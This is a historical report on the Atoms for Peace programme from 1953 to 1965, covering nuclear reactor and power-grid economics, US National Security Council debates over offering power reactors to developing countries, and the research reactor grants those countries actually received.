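# Promised and delivered: nuclear benefits for developing countries since Atoms for Peace (1953)

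## Reactors, grids and the cost of nuclear electricity

Atoms for Peace was the United States programme of civil nuclear cooperation that followed President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. It promised research reactors, training, nuclear materials and, eventually, electricity to countries that had none of the technology. This report covers how much of this developing countries received, how the shortfall affected the programme's standing, and whether the history is relevant to today's promises to share the benefits of advanced artificial intelligence with the same parts of the world. Much of the answer depends on a few facts about reactors, power grids and interest rates.

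### Research reactors and power reactors

A nuclear reactor splits atoms, usually of uranium, in a controlled chain reaction that releases heat and neutrons. Research reactors are built to supply neutrons, which scientists use to probe materials. Technicians also place samples in the neutron stream to make radioactive isotopes for hospitals and laboratories, and students use the reactors to learn reactor physics. The heat is an unwanted by-product and is not used to generate electricity.

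A power reactor is built to produce heat, which raises steam to drive a turbine and generator. About two thirds of the heat escapes to the surroundings, so a plant with an electric output of 1,000 megawatts (MW) produces about 3,000 MW of heat. Egypt's first research reactor, which started up in 1961, produced 2 MW of heat, and Pakistan's, which started up in 1965, produced 5 MW. A research reactor in the 1950s cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars, while a large power plant cost hundreds of millions. A country could run a research reactor for decades and be no closer to affording a power plant.

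### Fuel, suppliers and conditions

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is U-238, which does not. Enriched uranium contains more U-235, typically 3 to 5 per cent in power reactor fuel and up to 20 per cent, sometimes over 90, in research reactor fuel. The two isotopes are chemically the same and differ in mass by little more than 1 per cent, so separating them required enormous plants. In the 1950s and 1960s very few states had such plants, and they had built them for weapons.

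Whether a buyer needs enriched fuel depends on the reactor's design. The most common power reactors use ordinary water to slow the neutrons and carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel needs extra U-235 to make up for the loss. Reactors of the Canadian CANDU type use heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium. Heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons, so these reactors can run on natural uranium. But heavy water is difficult to make, so a newcomer that chose this design mostly replaced imports of enriched fuel with imports of heavy water.

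*Environmental implications of expanded utilization of nuclear energy* (1985), a United Nations Environment Programme paper, describes the arrangement a developing country could expect. A foreign company would build most of the plant, using local labour where possible. The country would import finished fuel assemblies and eventually send the spent fuel abroad. All the large commercial builders were in developed countries, and a country with three or four reactors could not justify the cost of its own fuel factories. Argentina, India and Pakistan had nonetheless built, or were building, the full set of fuel facilities.

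A utility that depends on a fuel supplier can still keep years of nuclear fuel in a small store, which is an advantage over oil. A 1,000 MW reactor replaces a quarter to a third of its fuel each year, about 30 tonnes, while a coal plant of that size burns some two million tonnes of coal. But manufacturers make fuel assemblies to fit a particular reactor design, and an owner with no stockpile and no second source has to shut down once deliveries stop. A lack of spare parts, or of engineers who know how to fit them, can have much the same effect.

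The plants that enrich reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so governments attached conditions to their nuclear exports. The United States supplied partner countries with nuclear material, equipment and information under bilateral treaties called agreements for cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear uses. It also applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspections intended to detect any diversion of civil material to weapons.

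### Why the cost is mostly the cost of building

A reactor costs more to build than an oil-fired power station but less to fuel. The IAEA's *Market Survey for Nuclear Power* (1973), which covered 14 developing countries, put the construction cost of a reactor at 1.4 to 2.2 times that of an oil-fired plant, depending on the country, the size and the cost model. Nuclear fuel cost 50 to 60 US cents per million kilocalories of heat, against 130 to 200 cents for imported oil. If a third of the heat becomes electricity, that is about 0.14 cents of nuclear fuel per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

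Most of the rest of the bill is the repayment of what the plant cost to build. Suppose a utility borrows the money at a yearly interest rate r and repays it in n equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is then this fraction of the sum borrowed:

r(1+r)^n / ((1+r)^n − 1)

Engineers call the fraction the capital recovery factor. The *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation* from NLR, a US government energy laboratory, then divides the yearly instalment by the electricity the plant produces in a year. One kilowatt of capacity running at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year would produce 8,760 kWh. Real plants stop for refuelling, repairs and lack of demand, and the load factor is their actual output as a share of that maximum.

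As an example, a plant might cost $1,000 per kilowatt, repaid over 30 years. This price is illustrative but plausible, since UNEP cites an analysis in which US plants completed in 1978 cost $887 per kilowatt in 1979 dollars. At 5 per cent interest, the annual repayment factor is 0.065, so the plant must earn $65 a year per kilowatt of capacity to cover its capital cost, before fuel and staff.

| Interest rate | Load factor | Yearly repayment per kW | Yearly output per kW | Capital cost per kWh |
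|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $65 | 7,008 kWh | 0.9 cents |
| 10% | 80% | $106 | 7,008 kWh | 1.5 cents |
| 10% | 45% | $106 | 3,942 kWh | 2.7 cents |

The reactor is the same in all three rows, but the capital cost of its electricity is three times as high in the last row as in the first. Interest and idle time also raise the cost of electricity from an oil-fired plant, but by less, because there is less capital to repay and an idle oil plant saves its fuel, while an idle reactor saves very little. Nuclear power can therefore look like an excellent investment to a large utility with cheap credit and a poor one to a small utility without it, even when both use the same engineering data.

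A 45 per cent load factor was well within the range of actual experience. Across 206 plants worldwide, the average lifetime load factor up to 1982 was 63 per cent, according to UNEP, and several of the plants in developing countries lay between 22 and 50 per cent. The developing-country sample is small, since only 16 plants were running in six developing countries at the end of 1983, and about one plant in six worldwide did no better than 50 per cent. Construction in developing countries also tended to cost 20 to 25 per cent more than in the United States.

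The table also leaves out the interest that builds up before the plant sells any electricity. If a utility borrows the money evenly over six years of construction at 10 per cent interest, its debt when the plant opens is about a third larger than the total construction bills. Longer construction adds more interest. American plants finished in 1971 had taken an average of 5.5 years to build, and those due in 1988 were projected to take an average of 8.1 years.

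### How large a unit a grid can carry

Storing electricity on a large scale is difficult, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When a large unit trips (shuts off automatically because of a fault), the remaining generators slow down under the extra load, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second (hertz). If it falls far enough, other generators disconnect to prevent damage, which reduces supply further and can black out the whole country within moments.

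Planners therefore limit the size of the largest unit. The IAEA's *What are Small Modular Reactors (SMRs)?* gives the common rule that a single plant should make up no more than 10 per cent of installed grid capacity. UNEP used a looser limit of 15 per cent of peak demand, which it translated into about 13 per cent of capacity. A 600 MW unit needs a grid of about 6,000 MW under the first rule and about 4,600 MW under the second.

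The IAEA's *Introducing Nuclear Power Plants into Electrical Power Systems of Limited Capacity* (1987), a guidebook for utilities in developing countries, works through an example of how grid size limits reactor size. A 900 MW reactor trips on a 50-hertz grid with 6,000 MW of installed capacity, of which 4,000 MW is generating at the time. Demand falls slightly as the frequency drops, because motors turn more slowly, and the guidebook assumes a reduction of 280 MW for each hertz. To restore the balance, the frequency would have to fall by 900/280, or about 3.2 hertz, to 46.8 hertz, but most generating units disconnect at 47 to 47.5. With a 600 MW reactor on the same grid, the frequency would fall by 2.1 hertz to 47.9, just high enough for the other generators to stay connected.

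The rule can be relaxed somewhat with strong lines to neighbouring countries, power stations held in reserve, and automatic equipment that cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. In the 900 MW case, the frequency starts falling at 1.8 hertz per second, so the equipment has a couple of seconds to act. The price of the reactor does not include the cost of these measures.

Any large power station raises these problems, but a reactor adds some of its own. Its fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and the pumps that cool it normally run on power from the grid. The IAEA's *Interfacing Nuclear Power Plants with the Electric Grid* notes that when a large reactor trips, it can degrade the grid supply it then needs for cooling, leaving it dependent on diesel generators and batteries. Light-water reactors also close for four to eight weeks every 12 to 18 months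 to refuel, and other stations have to cover for them. A reactor produces its cheapest electricity at constant full power. On a small grid, demand at night may be too low for that, so the load factor drops towards the bottom row of the table and each unit of electricity costs more.

The IAEA's 1987 guidebook reports that industrial countries had absorbed units of up to 1,300 MW, while units of only 220 MW had run into severe trouble on the weak grids of developing countries. Unsteady frequency, poor protective equipment and few interconnections on those grids added to the problem of unit size.

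Most developing countries' power systems were far below the threshold. According to the IAEA's *Interaction of Grid Characteristics with Design and Performance of Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), 60 of the agency's 110 member states had power systems below 2,000 MW in 1980 and would face "extreme problems" in adding a nuclear plant. Only about 20, those above 12,000 MW, could easily add a large one. The IAEA's 1973 survey had expected Pakistan to have about 3,400 MW by the end of 1979 and Jamaica between 800 and 950 MW, which would limit single units to roughly 340 MW in Pakistan and 80 to 95 MW in Jamaica.

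Grids were far smaller when Atoms for Peace began. Projecting the 1979 figures back at 9.2 per cent a year, the rate at which public power systems in developing countries grew in the late 1970s, gives a rough estimate for 1960 of 640 MW in Pakistan and 150 to 180 MW in Jamaica. Growth was surely not this steady, so the estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude. That is enough to apply the one-tenth rule, which would have limited the largest unit in 1960 to around 60 MW in Pakistan and under 20 MW in Jamaica.

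### Why not build small reactors?

Building a smaller reactor, the obvious remedy, raises the cost per kilowatt because of lost economies of scale. A reactor with a fifth of the output still needs a containment building, a control room, safety systems, a licence and trained staff, and few of these cost only a fifth as much. UNEP gives the cost per kilowatt as a multiple of the cost at 1,000 MW: 1.19 at 600 MW, 1.5 at 400 MW, 2.1 at 200 MW and 2.8 at 100 MW. A 200 MW plant therefore costs 42 per cent as much as a 1,000 MW plant but delivers 20 per cent of the power.

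In the earlier example, if the large plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, a 200 MW plant, the biggest that a 2,000 MW grid should take, costs $2,100 per kilowatt. At 10 per cent interest, the small plant's capital cost is 3.2 cents per kWh with a load factor of 80 per cent and 5.7 cents with a load factor of 45 per cent. The owner of the large plant, borrowing at 5 per cent, pays 0.9 cents. This comparison assumes that one buyer has every disadvantage, and a well-run small plant with a soft loan would do much better. But the disadvantages tended to occur together, because small grids, expensive credit and patchy operation are all common in poor economies.

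Manufacturers had little reason to build small reactors because demand was for large ones. By the early 1970s they had almost no interest in selling units below 400 to 600 MW, and in 1985 none offered a plant under 300 MW. World Nuclear News' *Developing world needs small and medium reactors* reports that Mohamed ElBaradei later said, as head of the IAEA, that vendors had in a way missed out by not offering smaller units.

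A developing country could not simply wait for its grid to catch up with reactor sizes, because new reactors were getting larger too. By UNEP's figures, the average new reactor worldwide grew from about 200 MW in 1965 to about 900 MW in 1982, or roughly 9 per cent a year. The grids of developing countries were growing at about the same rate in the late 1970s. The average reactor ordered by these countries also grew, from under 200 MW in the early 1960s to nearly 800 MW in the late 1970s, and several governments planned plants larger than their grids could safely carry.

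## The promise of 1953 and the doubts inside Washington, 1953–1956

### What Eisenhower offered

At the end of 1953, no nuclear power station anywhere supplied electricity to a public grid. What is Nuclear's *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* mentions that an experimental American reactor had generated some electricity in 1951. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons and controlled its reactor technology, was still trying to persuade reluctant companies to invest in power plants.

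Most of Eisenhower's (1953) speech to the United Nations, *Atoms for Peace*, was about weapons. Near the end, he proposed that the nuclear powers hand over part of their stockpiles of uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and work out how to allocate it to peaceful uses. Experts would apply atomic energy to agriculture and medicine, and one particular aim would be to provide plentiful electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

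Eisenhower committed himself to little of this. He promised to hold private talks with the other powers in good faith, and to put before Congress any plan that met four conditions. The plan had to give researchers all the material they needed, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, show people everywhere that the great powers put human aspirations ahead of armaments, and open a new channel for negotiation. Electricity for poor countries was not one of the conditions, and he mentioned it only as something the agency would do if it were created. He gave no dates, amounts or prices, named no country that would get a reactor, and did not mention who would pay for one. He expected the first contributions of material to be small.

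Eisenhower was less careful about the technology. He said peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" because the capability was "already proved". He then asked who could doubt that scientists and engineers, given enough fissionable material, would rapidly turn this capability into "universal, efficient and economic usage". The capability did exist, since a reactor had already produced electricity. But he implied that a shortage of material was the main obstacle to cheap power. Although donated enriched uranium would have solved a real problem, countries would still have needed money to build the power station.

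The AEC had been more cautious a few months earlier. In a May 1953 policy statement to Congress, reprinted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it described economically competitive nuclear power as a goal of national importance, which implied that the country had not yet achieved it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was another obstacle because it kept reactor technology tightly secret, and Eisenhower signed a less restrictive act only in August 1954. The Soviet Union offered the planned agency 50 kilograms of fissile material in July 1955, but the pool stayed marginal, and the United States supplied fuel and equipment mainly through agreements with individual countries.

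Governments in poorer countries took the offer seriously and argued about its terms. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told parliament that peaceful atomic energy mattered far more to underdeveloped countries than to developed ones. He also noticed that the proposed contributions included "normal uranium" and objected to any plan that would put India's ores and mines under an outside authority.

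### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, made a much larger promise on 16 September 1954. He told science writers in New York that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter", know of great famines only from history, and live far longer than their parents.

People still disagree about what Strauss had in mind. His son and his biographer Richard Pfau held that he meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei such as those of hydrogen. The United States was then running a secret fusion programme, which would explain why he did not say so. But listeners who heard the head of the AEC talk about atomic electricity in 1954 had good reason to think he meant uranium reactors, and most people have understood the phrase that way since.

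On either reading, Strauss was describing American homes a generation later and was not offering anything to Pakistan or Jamaica. Electricity that is too cheap to meter is also not necessarily free. If nearly all of a plant's costs are fixed, a utility might sensibly charge each household a flat fee instead of reading meters, but the fee would still have to repay the cost of the plant.

### "A cruel deception": the council meeting of 10 February 1955

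Five months after Strauss's speech, the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials settled foreign and defence policy, discussed a draft paper called "Atomic Power Abroad". The Planning Board, which prepared the council's papers, had considered whether the United States should build a 50 to 100 MW power reactor in a foreign country short of electricity.

The top-secret minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 10 February quote the board's answer. The board saw "great psychological advantages" in such a reactor, but it also saw that a plant built with the world watching might run irregularly, cost more than predicted or fail altogether. Countries that had hoped for the reactor and did not get it would resent the choice. Financing the plant without an American subsidy was also a problem, so the board recommended only "continuing study".

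The board's one concrete proposal was an experimental power reactor in the United States on which American and foreign scientists would work together. Strauss opposed it. He predicted a "Tower of Babel", did not want to show foreigners advanced designs, and thought it more sensible to build reactors where people could use them, for example in Brazil. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also opposed it and added that people generally overestimated the American lead in nuclear power, which Strauss disputed. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, wanted to drop the idea of building power plants abroad, at least for the time being.

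John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was alarmed. He read out parts of the 1953 speech and of Eisenhower's remarks at the start of work on Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station, and pointed out that the technical people had approved both. The United States had spent more than a year presenting atomic power as a great boon it was about to give the world. If the offer now turned out to be "a dud and a bluff", the country would be in a very serious position. Dulles thought that if the speeches had promised more than the government had achieved, that might usefully spur it to catch up, and he dreaded the Soviet Union getting there first.

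Dulles then asked Strauss whether the United States was actually going to build power reactors in advanced countries such as Belgium, Britain and Canada. Strauss replied that those countries would build their own, with their own money and American advice. For poorer countries, he listed research reactors, training schools and libraries. Dulles said the draft seemed to mean that the United States would build no power reactors abroad. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, agreed that the passage was misleading and wanted to delete it.

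Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant for national security, explained that the United States would help build power reactors in countries advanced enough to use them. He called it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technology to use such plants.

Eisenhower replied that the country could train people to run a reactor in the time it took to build one. Cutler asked whether the president realised that most reactors the United States built abroad would need an American subsidy. Eisenhower disputed this, saying that nuclear power might be uneconomic in the United States for some time and still be economic in the countries of the Andes. When Wilson kept returning to costs, Eisenhower answered, "with impatience" according to the minutes, that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal.

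This argument has some merit, because a reactor does not have to beat cheap American coal to be worth building where coal is expensive. A 1,000 MW coal plant burns about two million tonnes a year, so at a load factor of 80 per cent and $62 a ton, the coal alone would cost about 1.8 cents per kWh. At that price, even a fairly expensive reactor could compete. But $62 was what "people in Paris" paid, which may well have been a household price rather than a power station's bulk price. The Andean countries also lacked Paris's large grid and supply of engineers, and they had rivers they could dam. Training during construction would have dealt with the shortage of operators, but not with small grids or expensive credit. Nobody in the recorded discussion asked how large a unit a developing country's grid could carry.

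Humphrey remarked that most people had no idea how long such pioneering work takes. Eisenhower replied that he had made technicians check every line of his speeches on the subject to avoid "any suggestion of false optimism". He added that, given the state of the world, it was worth taking a small risk. The speech could pass such a check and still mislead, because its most optimistic passage about cost was a question and its passage about power-starved areas described the purpose of a future agency.

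Fourteen months after Eisenhower offered electricity to power-starved areas, the council put off a decision. It asked Strauss to report on the whole programme, with examples of how the costs of building and running reactors compared with those of conventional power in selected foreign countries.

### A policy for small reactors, March 1955

A month later Eisenhower approved a revised paper, NSC 5507/2, as national policy. Its objectives were to maintain American leadership in peaceful atomic energy, spread the technology in friendly nations as quickly as possible, keep the non-communist world united, forestall the Soviet Union, secure access to uranium and prevent diversion to weapons.

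Paragraph 27-e mattered most for poor countries. It directed the government to design and build a small civilian power reactor in the United States as soon as possible, as a step towards small reactors that would be useful abroad. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for 10 March, Strauss said he no longer cared to continue opposing it.

At the same meeting, the Treasury and the Budget Bureau argued that foreign governments should buy or lease nuclear material and equipment, with gifts only in exceptional cases. The budget director, Rowland Hughes, said that without such a rule countries would line up for handouts. Eisenhower asked him, somewhat sharply, whether he imagined that corporals would negotiate over a power reactor for, say, Colombia. Under the final policy, sale or lease was preferred, but other terms were allowed where they served American interests.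 Eisenhower also objected to a draft passage on private finance, saying that he believed in private enterprise but that the emphasis should be on getting the job done.

He was equally open about publicity. Many of the measures in the paper were for "psychological and political advantages", he said, so why not put a submarine's reactor in a merchant ship and send it around the world as "a travelling showcase"? He hoped to have something like this before the conference of Asian and African states in Indonesia the following month. Strauss thought it could be done as a stunt in about ninety days, but he preferred to spend two years on a proper design. The council ordered an urgent study of the ship. It also approved a passage giving reasons for building the Shippingport prototype at home. One was to avoid repercussions from trouble with "an insufficiently tested power reactor abroad".

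### Geneva, August 1955

The United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva that summer, and none of these doubts were visible there. According to *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, by the historian of science Krige, Strauss first suggested a scientific conference in December 1953 because he thought it might win scientists over to the president's plan. By the IAEA's count, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and 1,428 participants attended. Reactor scientists from the Soviet Union and the West could at last compare their work fairly openly, and TIME's *The Atomic Future* quoted AEC commissioner Willard Libby, who was delighted that everybody now felt free to talk.

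Energy for development was a main subject of the conference from the opening session, when experts from 14 countries discussed it, according to *Power Needs of World* (1955) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy department, presided over the conference and gave one of the papers. He explained that much of India's energy came from burning wood, cattle dung and farm waste. Even if India harnessed all its rivers, hydroelectricity would supply only about a seventh of the energy that came from burning such waste, according to the press report *India's Power*. Other resources could not give Indians an American standard of living, so the country would need atomic energy.

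Bhabha made a strong case about need, but it did not establish that reactors could meet that need at a price India could afford. He also predicted that scientists would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades, in what TIME considered the most stirring talk of the first week. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

The Americans' main exhibit was a working research reactor with a heat output of 10 kilowatts, which they flew in and installed in a wooden chalet in the grounds of the Palais des Nations. Some 50,000 people came to see it, and technically qualified visitors could operate the controls. Union Carbide, the company that operated the reactor's parent laboratory, said in a document quoted by Krige that the exhibit should show that people could design, build and run a reactor "in complete safety without elaborate preparations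 or complicated facilities". That may have been fair for a 10-kilowatt reactor, but a power station produces tens of thousands of times as much heat.

The Soviet delegation brought a model of its power plant, which had begun to supply 5 MW to the grid in 1954. At a trade fair in the city, some 50 British companies and 16 American ones offered nuclear equipment, and the British reportedly had serious enquiries from 33 countries within days. The United States also published the world's first price list for enriched uranium, uranium metal and heavy water, according to the press report *Industrial Use of Atom*. Buyers could now work out the cost of fuel, but they still had only estimates for the cost of a commercial power station because nobody had finished one. The IAEA's *Prospects for Small and Medium Power Reactors* reports that the second Geneva conference, in 1958, reversed the general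 optimism of the first.

### Strauss before the council, 9 February 1956

Eleven months after NSC 5507/2, the AEC had not begun to build the small reactor, of about 10 MW, that the Planning Board had wanted. Most of the board's members told the council that the AEC had not complied. At the National Security Council (1956) meeting on 9 February, Strauss joked that he faced "soft impeachment" for incompetence and insubordination.

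His main defence was that the policy contradicted itself. Paragraph 27-e called for a small reactor as soon as possible, which he and Dulles both understood to mean using public money. But an earlier paragraph called for private finance wherever possible, and the AEC had given priority to that one. He also argued that several American companies were developing power reactors, some of which would surely suit foreign buyers, and that there had been no point in a crash programme before the law allowed the AEC to donate the fuel. Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, was not satisfied. He objected that a year had gone by, foreigners were clamouring, and the United States had "only paper plans".

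Strauss and Stassen also disagreed about whether the AEC had agreed to the paragraph. Stassen remembered that it had, while Strauss insisted that it had dissented vigorously. The minutes of March 1955 partly support both accounts, since Strauss opposed the paragraph and then withdrew his opposition. Eisenhower's recollection was more helpful to Strauss. He remembered a strong emphasis on private financing when the council adopted the policy, although he had argued that getting the job done should come first.

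Strauss also objected on technical grounds, saying there was no sense in building a 10 MW reactor for use abroad if a 40 MW one would produce cheaper power. He was right about economies of scale, but the larger reactor would have been too big for many of the places meant to receive it. Jamaica's grid, by a rough estimate, was 150 to 180 MW in 1960, so the one-tenth rule would have allowed a 10 MW unit but not a 40 MW one.

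Strauss also warned the council about safety. He said that power reactors were not simple machines to hand over to unskilled people, and that American prestige would suffer badly if a reactor in Spain, for example, blew up and killed thousands because its operators lacked training. Six months earlier, his agency had invited visitors in Geneva to work the controls of a reactor.

Dulles said he did not doubt that the AEC was doing its best, but it seemed to him that "our propaganda had outrun our technical ability". He said that after the president's speech it was essential to move fast, to avoid disillusionment abroad and to get ahead of a Soviet offer. Eisenhower agreed, but asked where Strauss would put the perfect 10 MW reactor if he built it, and which countries wanted one. Nobody had settled this in the two years since the speech. Eisenhower also asked why Westinghouse could not build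 a reactor for Argentina if it could build one for Belgium. Strauss pointed out that the Belgians were paying the whole cost of theirs.

Humphrey suggested changing the wording of the directive instead of the policy, and the council did so. It found that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had made "substantial progress", and it replaced the instruction to build a small reactor with one to "encourage and facilitate" the development of reactors "of an appropriate size and design for use abroad", with private money where possible and public money where American leadership required it. The same month Eisenhower approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of nuclear material for reactors, which the AEC called the most important step towards peaceful uses in that half-year. The government had again moved faster on fuel than on plants, and no one had yet agreed to build or buy the small export reactor.

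### Did they mean it?

Krige calls Atoms for Peace a "polyvalent propaganda exercise", meant to distract from a huge expansion of the American arsenal. It grew from 841 warheads in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Eisenhower's aides also discussed setting the American donation at a level that the United States could easily spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match, which is good evidence that calculation went into the speech.

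Other parts of Krige's case are weaker. He presents the offer as a response to the outcry over Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and he dates the test to March 1953. The test took place in March 1954, nearly three months after the speech, so the outcry cannot explain why Eisenhower made the offer, though it may help to explain how hard the administration promoted the programme afterwards. Krige also says the American contribution to the international pool grew to 40,000 kilograms, but the AEC intended that material for reactors at home as well as abroad.

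Another historian, Jacob Darwin Hamblin, gives a longer version of the propaganda reading in *A Thousand Years into One*, a chapter of *The Wretched Atom*. Democrats had already publicised radioisotopes and irradiated seeds, and had called for a global atomic Marshall Plan soon after President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. Hamblin argues that politicians used the peaceful atom to soften the political effects of each escalation in weapons. In his view, Eisenhower added bipartisan agreement on how to talk about the peaceful atom rather than a new programme.

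The council minutes support calling the programme "propaganda", a word Dulles himself used, but give less support to the idea that its main purpose was to distract from the bomb. On 10 February 1955 the council discussed how to announce the effects of fallout and, two agenda items later, atomic power abroad, but nobody on record connected the two. The recurring worry was that the Soviet Union would offer reactors first. These meetings took place more than a year after the speech, so they are better evidence of why the government kept the programme going than of why it began. But Eisenhower's behaviour in them is hard to reconcile with pure propaganda. In a top-secret meeting, with no public to impress, he argued to sceptical advisers that reactors could pay in poor countries.

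Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, studied the bilateral agreements and argues that they were meant to calm fears of the atom, support development, help American business and strengthen alliances. Drogan rejects the choice between real arms control and mere propaganda. Business and diplomacy overlapped. Nautilus' *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power* (2021) describes how John Jay Hopkins, whose company had made its name building warships, toured Japan in 1955 as an informal emissary of Atoms for Peace.

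This reading fits the minutes best. Eisenhower wanted to hurry the negotiations with Turkey because the Turks were strong allies and badly needed power, and he seems to have seen no tension between the two reasons. But Drogan's description of the programme as "synergistic" needs qualifying, because its aims conflicted over power reactors. Foreign policy required a small reactor quickly, while the preference for private finance left the work to companies that had little reason to build one for customers who could not pay.

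It is also possible that Eisenhower believed what he said and had poor estimates of the cost. His arguments about the Andes and Parisian coal sound sincere. But that explanation is generous to his government, because the council was still asking for basic cost comparisons in February 1955, and the warnings it did have, from Cutler, Wilson and the Planning Board, were sound. Eisenhower overruled these warnings, and the countries deciding whether to plan for nuclear power did not know about them because the minutes were secret.

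## Research reactors and training, 1955–1965

The United States could supply research reactors before it could supply a commercial power station. American companies had working designs, and even a fairly poor government could afford a research reactor. Officials also thought that research reactors had to come first. A January 1955 draft from the Operations Coordinating Board, which coordinated how National Security Council decisions were carried out, gives the reason in parentheses. The draft, *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects*, says that no country could realistically plan a power reactor without first having a group of trained people.

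The board's staff, who planned the announcements, recommended releasing news of peaceful projects just before and after expected big weapons stories, to reduce attention to the weapons. Nobody connected the projects to weapons publicity in the council's recorded discussions of atomic power abroad.

### How a country obtained a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a foreign government to negotiate an agreement for cooperation before it could use American fissile material in a reactor. The government could then lease enriched uranium from the AEC instead of buying it, but still had to pay a manufacturer to make the uranium into fuel elements. The AEC generally limited enrichment to 20 per cent, a level it did not consider weapons quality.

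Next the government chose an American manufacturer. By early 1957, about a dozen companies were competing keenly to export research reactors. Under the original offer, the recipient paid to build and run the reactor. The Operations Coordinating Board expected running it to cost between a few tens of thousands and several hundred thousand dollars a year.

From 1956 the United States also gave grants towards reactor construction. Historians usually put the grant at up to $350,000. All nineteen grants awarded by June 1959 were for exactly this sum, according to a progress report circulated that year by James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). Yugoslavia later received the same total, split into $200,000 for a reactor and $150,000 for equipment.

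The report lists the estimated cost of most of the projects, so it is possible to work out how far the grant went in five developing countries:

| Country | Heat output | Manufacturer | Estimated cost | Share covered by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | 0.25 MW | General Atomic | $0.75 million | 47% |
| Thailand | 1 MW | Curtiss-Wright | $0.82 million | 43% |
| Taiwan | 1 MW | International General Electric | $1.0 million | 35% |
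| Brazil | 5 MW | Babcock & Wilcox | $1.3 million | 27% |
| Venezuela | 3 MW | International General Electric | $5.0 million | 7% |

The South Vietnamese output is that of the finished reactor. The 1959 list has 100 MW, which must be a misprint for kilowatts.

The grant was generous for a small project, but the United States paid it only once the reactor was complete, so the government had to cover the full cost first. It was also a single payment, while the reactor had running costs every year. At $100,000 a year, these would add up to the amount of the grant in three and a half years.

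The last part of the offer was training. The AEC opened a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in March 1955. The first course was to last about seven months and cost about $500 in tuition. The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies in Tennessee taught the use of radioisotopes in four weeks. Doctors and biologists could spend longer with American research groups, and a few promising students from underdeveloped countries could study basic science for a year or two first. Officials assumed that foreign governments would be keen enough to pay for travel and living expenses, but were ready to use aid money where those costs would have kept people away.

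### Many agreements and few orders

Countries signed up quickly. Turkey's agreement took effect on 10 June 1955, and 17 more had done so by 11 August, three days after the Geneva conference opened. By late February 1957 the United States had negotiated research agreements with 33 countries, according to a joint progress report by the State Department and AEC (1957). About 19 were developing countries in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East.

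Far fewer countries had ordered a reactor than had signed an agreement. The text of the joint report gives a total of 16 research reactors ordered by 12 countries, while the table at the end lists 15 in 10 countries. Of these 15, 11 were for western Europe and 2 for Japan. The other two were for São Paulo in Brazil and a site near Caracas in Venezuela, so roughly 17 of the 19 developing countries with an agreement had not ordered a reactor.

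The programme was only three years old and reactors take time to plan, so it would be unfair to judge it on this alone. The two agencies described its first phase as "political rather than technical". They blamed the slow progress on shortages of dollars and scientists, legal problems such as liability for accidents, and local struggles over control of the new atomic bodies. They admitted that developing countries in particular had at first seen atomic energy as an immediate route to a better life. The agencies wrote that American representatives had mostly been alert to the danger of "over-selling", and that work in poorer countries now centred on training, laboratories and isotopes, while electricity would take much longer. This correction was sensible, but it came after the speeches and agreements.

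Orders picked up, and by June 1959, 17 American-made research reactors were running abroad and another 16 were under construction. But demand was falling by the following year, and the AEC closed the grant programme to new applications at the end of June 1960. A second progress report, which Lay circulated that autumn (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*), lists 22 grants, of which the United States had paid six. Half of the 22 were for western Europe and none were for Africa. Eight were for developing countries on a narrow definition: Brazil, Venezuela, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand, South Vietnam, Turkey and Pakistan.

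Those eight grants total $2.8 million, while the AEC expected the government's own nuclear power programme to need at least $2 billion during the 1960s. Fuel shipments were small as well. Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of U-235 for use abroad, but by October 1960 the United States had shipped about 625 or 825 kilograms to all countries, depending on which of the AEC's two figures for the earlier shipments is right.

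The American reports do not total reactors for developing countries separately, so only a minimum count is possible. At least six American research reactors had started up in such countries by the end of 1965: in the Congo (1959), Thailand (1962), South Vietnam (1963), Indonesia (1964), Colombia (1965) and Pakistan (1965). The grant projects in Brazil, Venezuela, Taiwan, South Korea and Turkey bring the count to eleven. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since a country could buy a reactor without a grant.

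The Soviet Union concentrated on its allies, supplying reactors to five countries in eastern Europe and a larger one to China. Outside the bloc, the recipients by 1959 were Yugoslavia and Egypt. Moscow had offered some kind of help to more than a dozen other countries, from Burma to Mexico, and Iraq hoped to receive a reactor as a gift.

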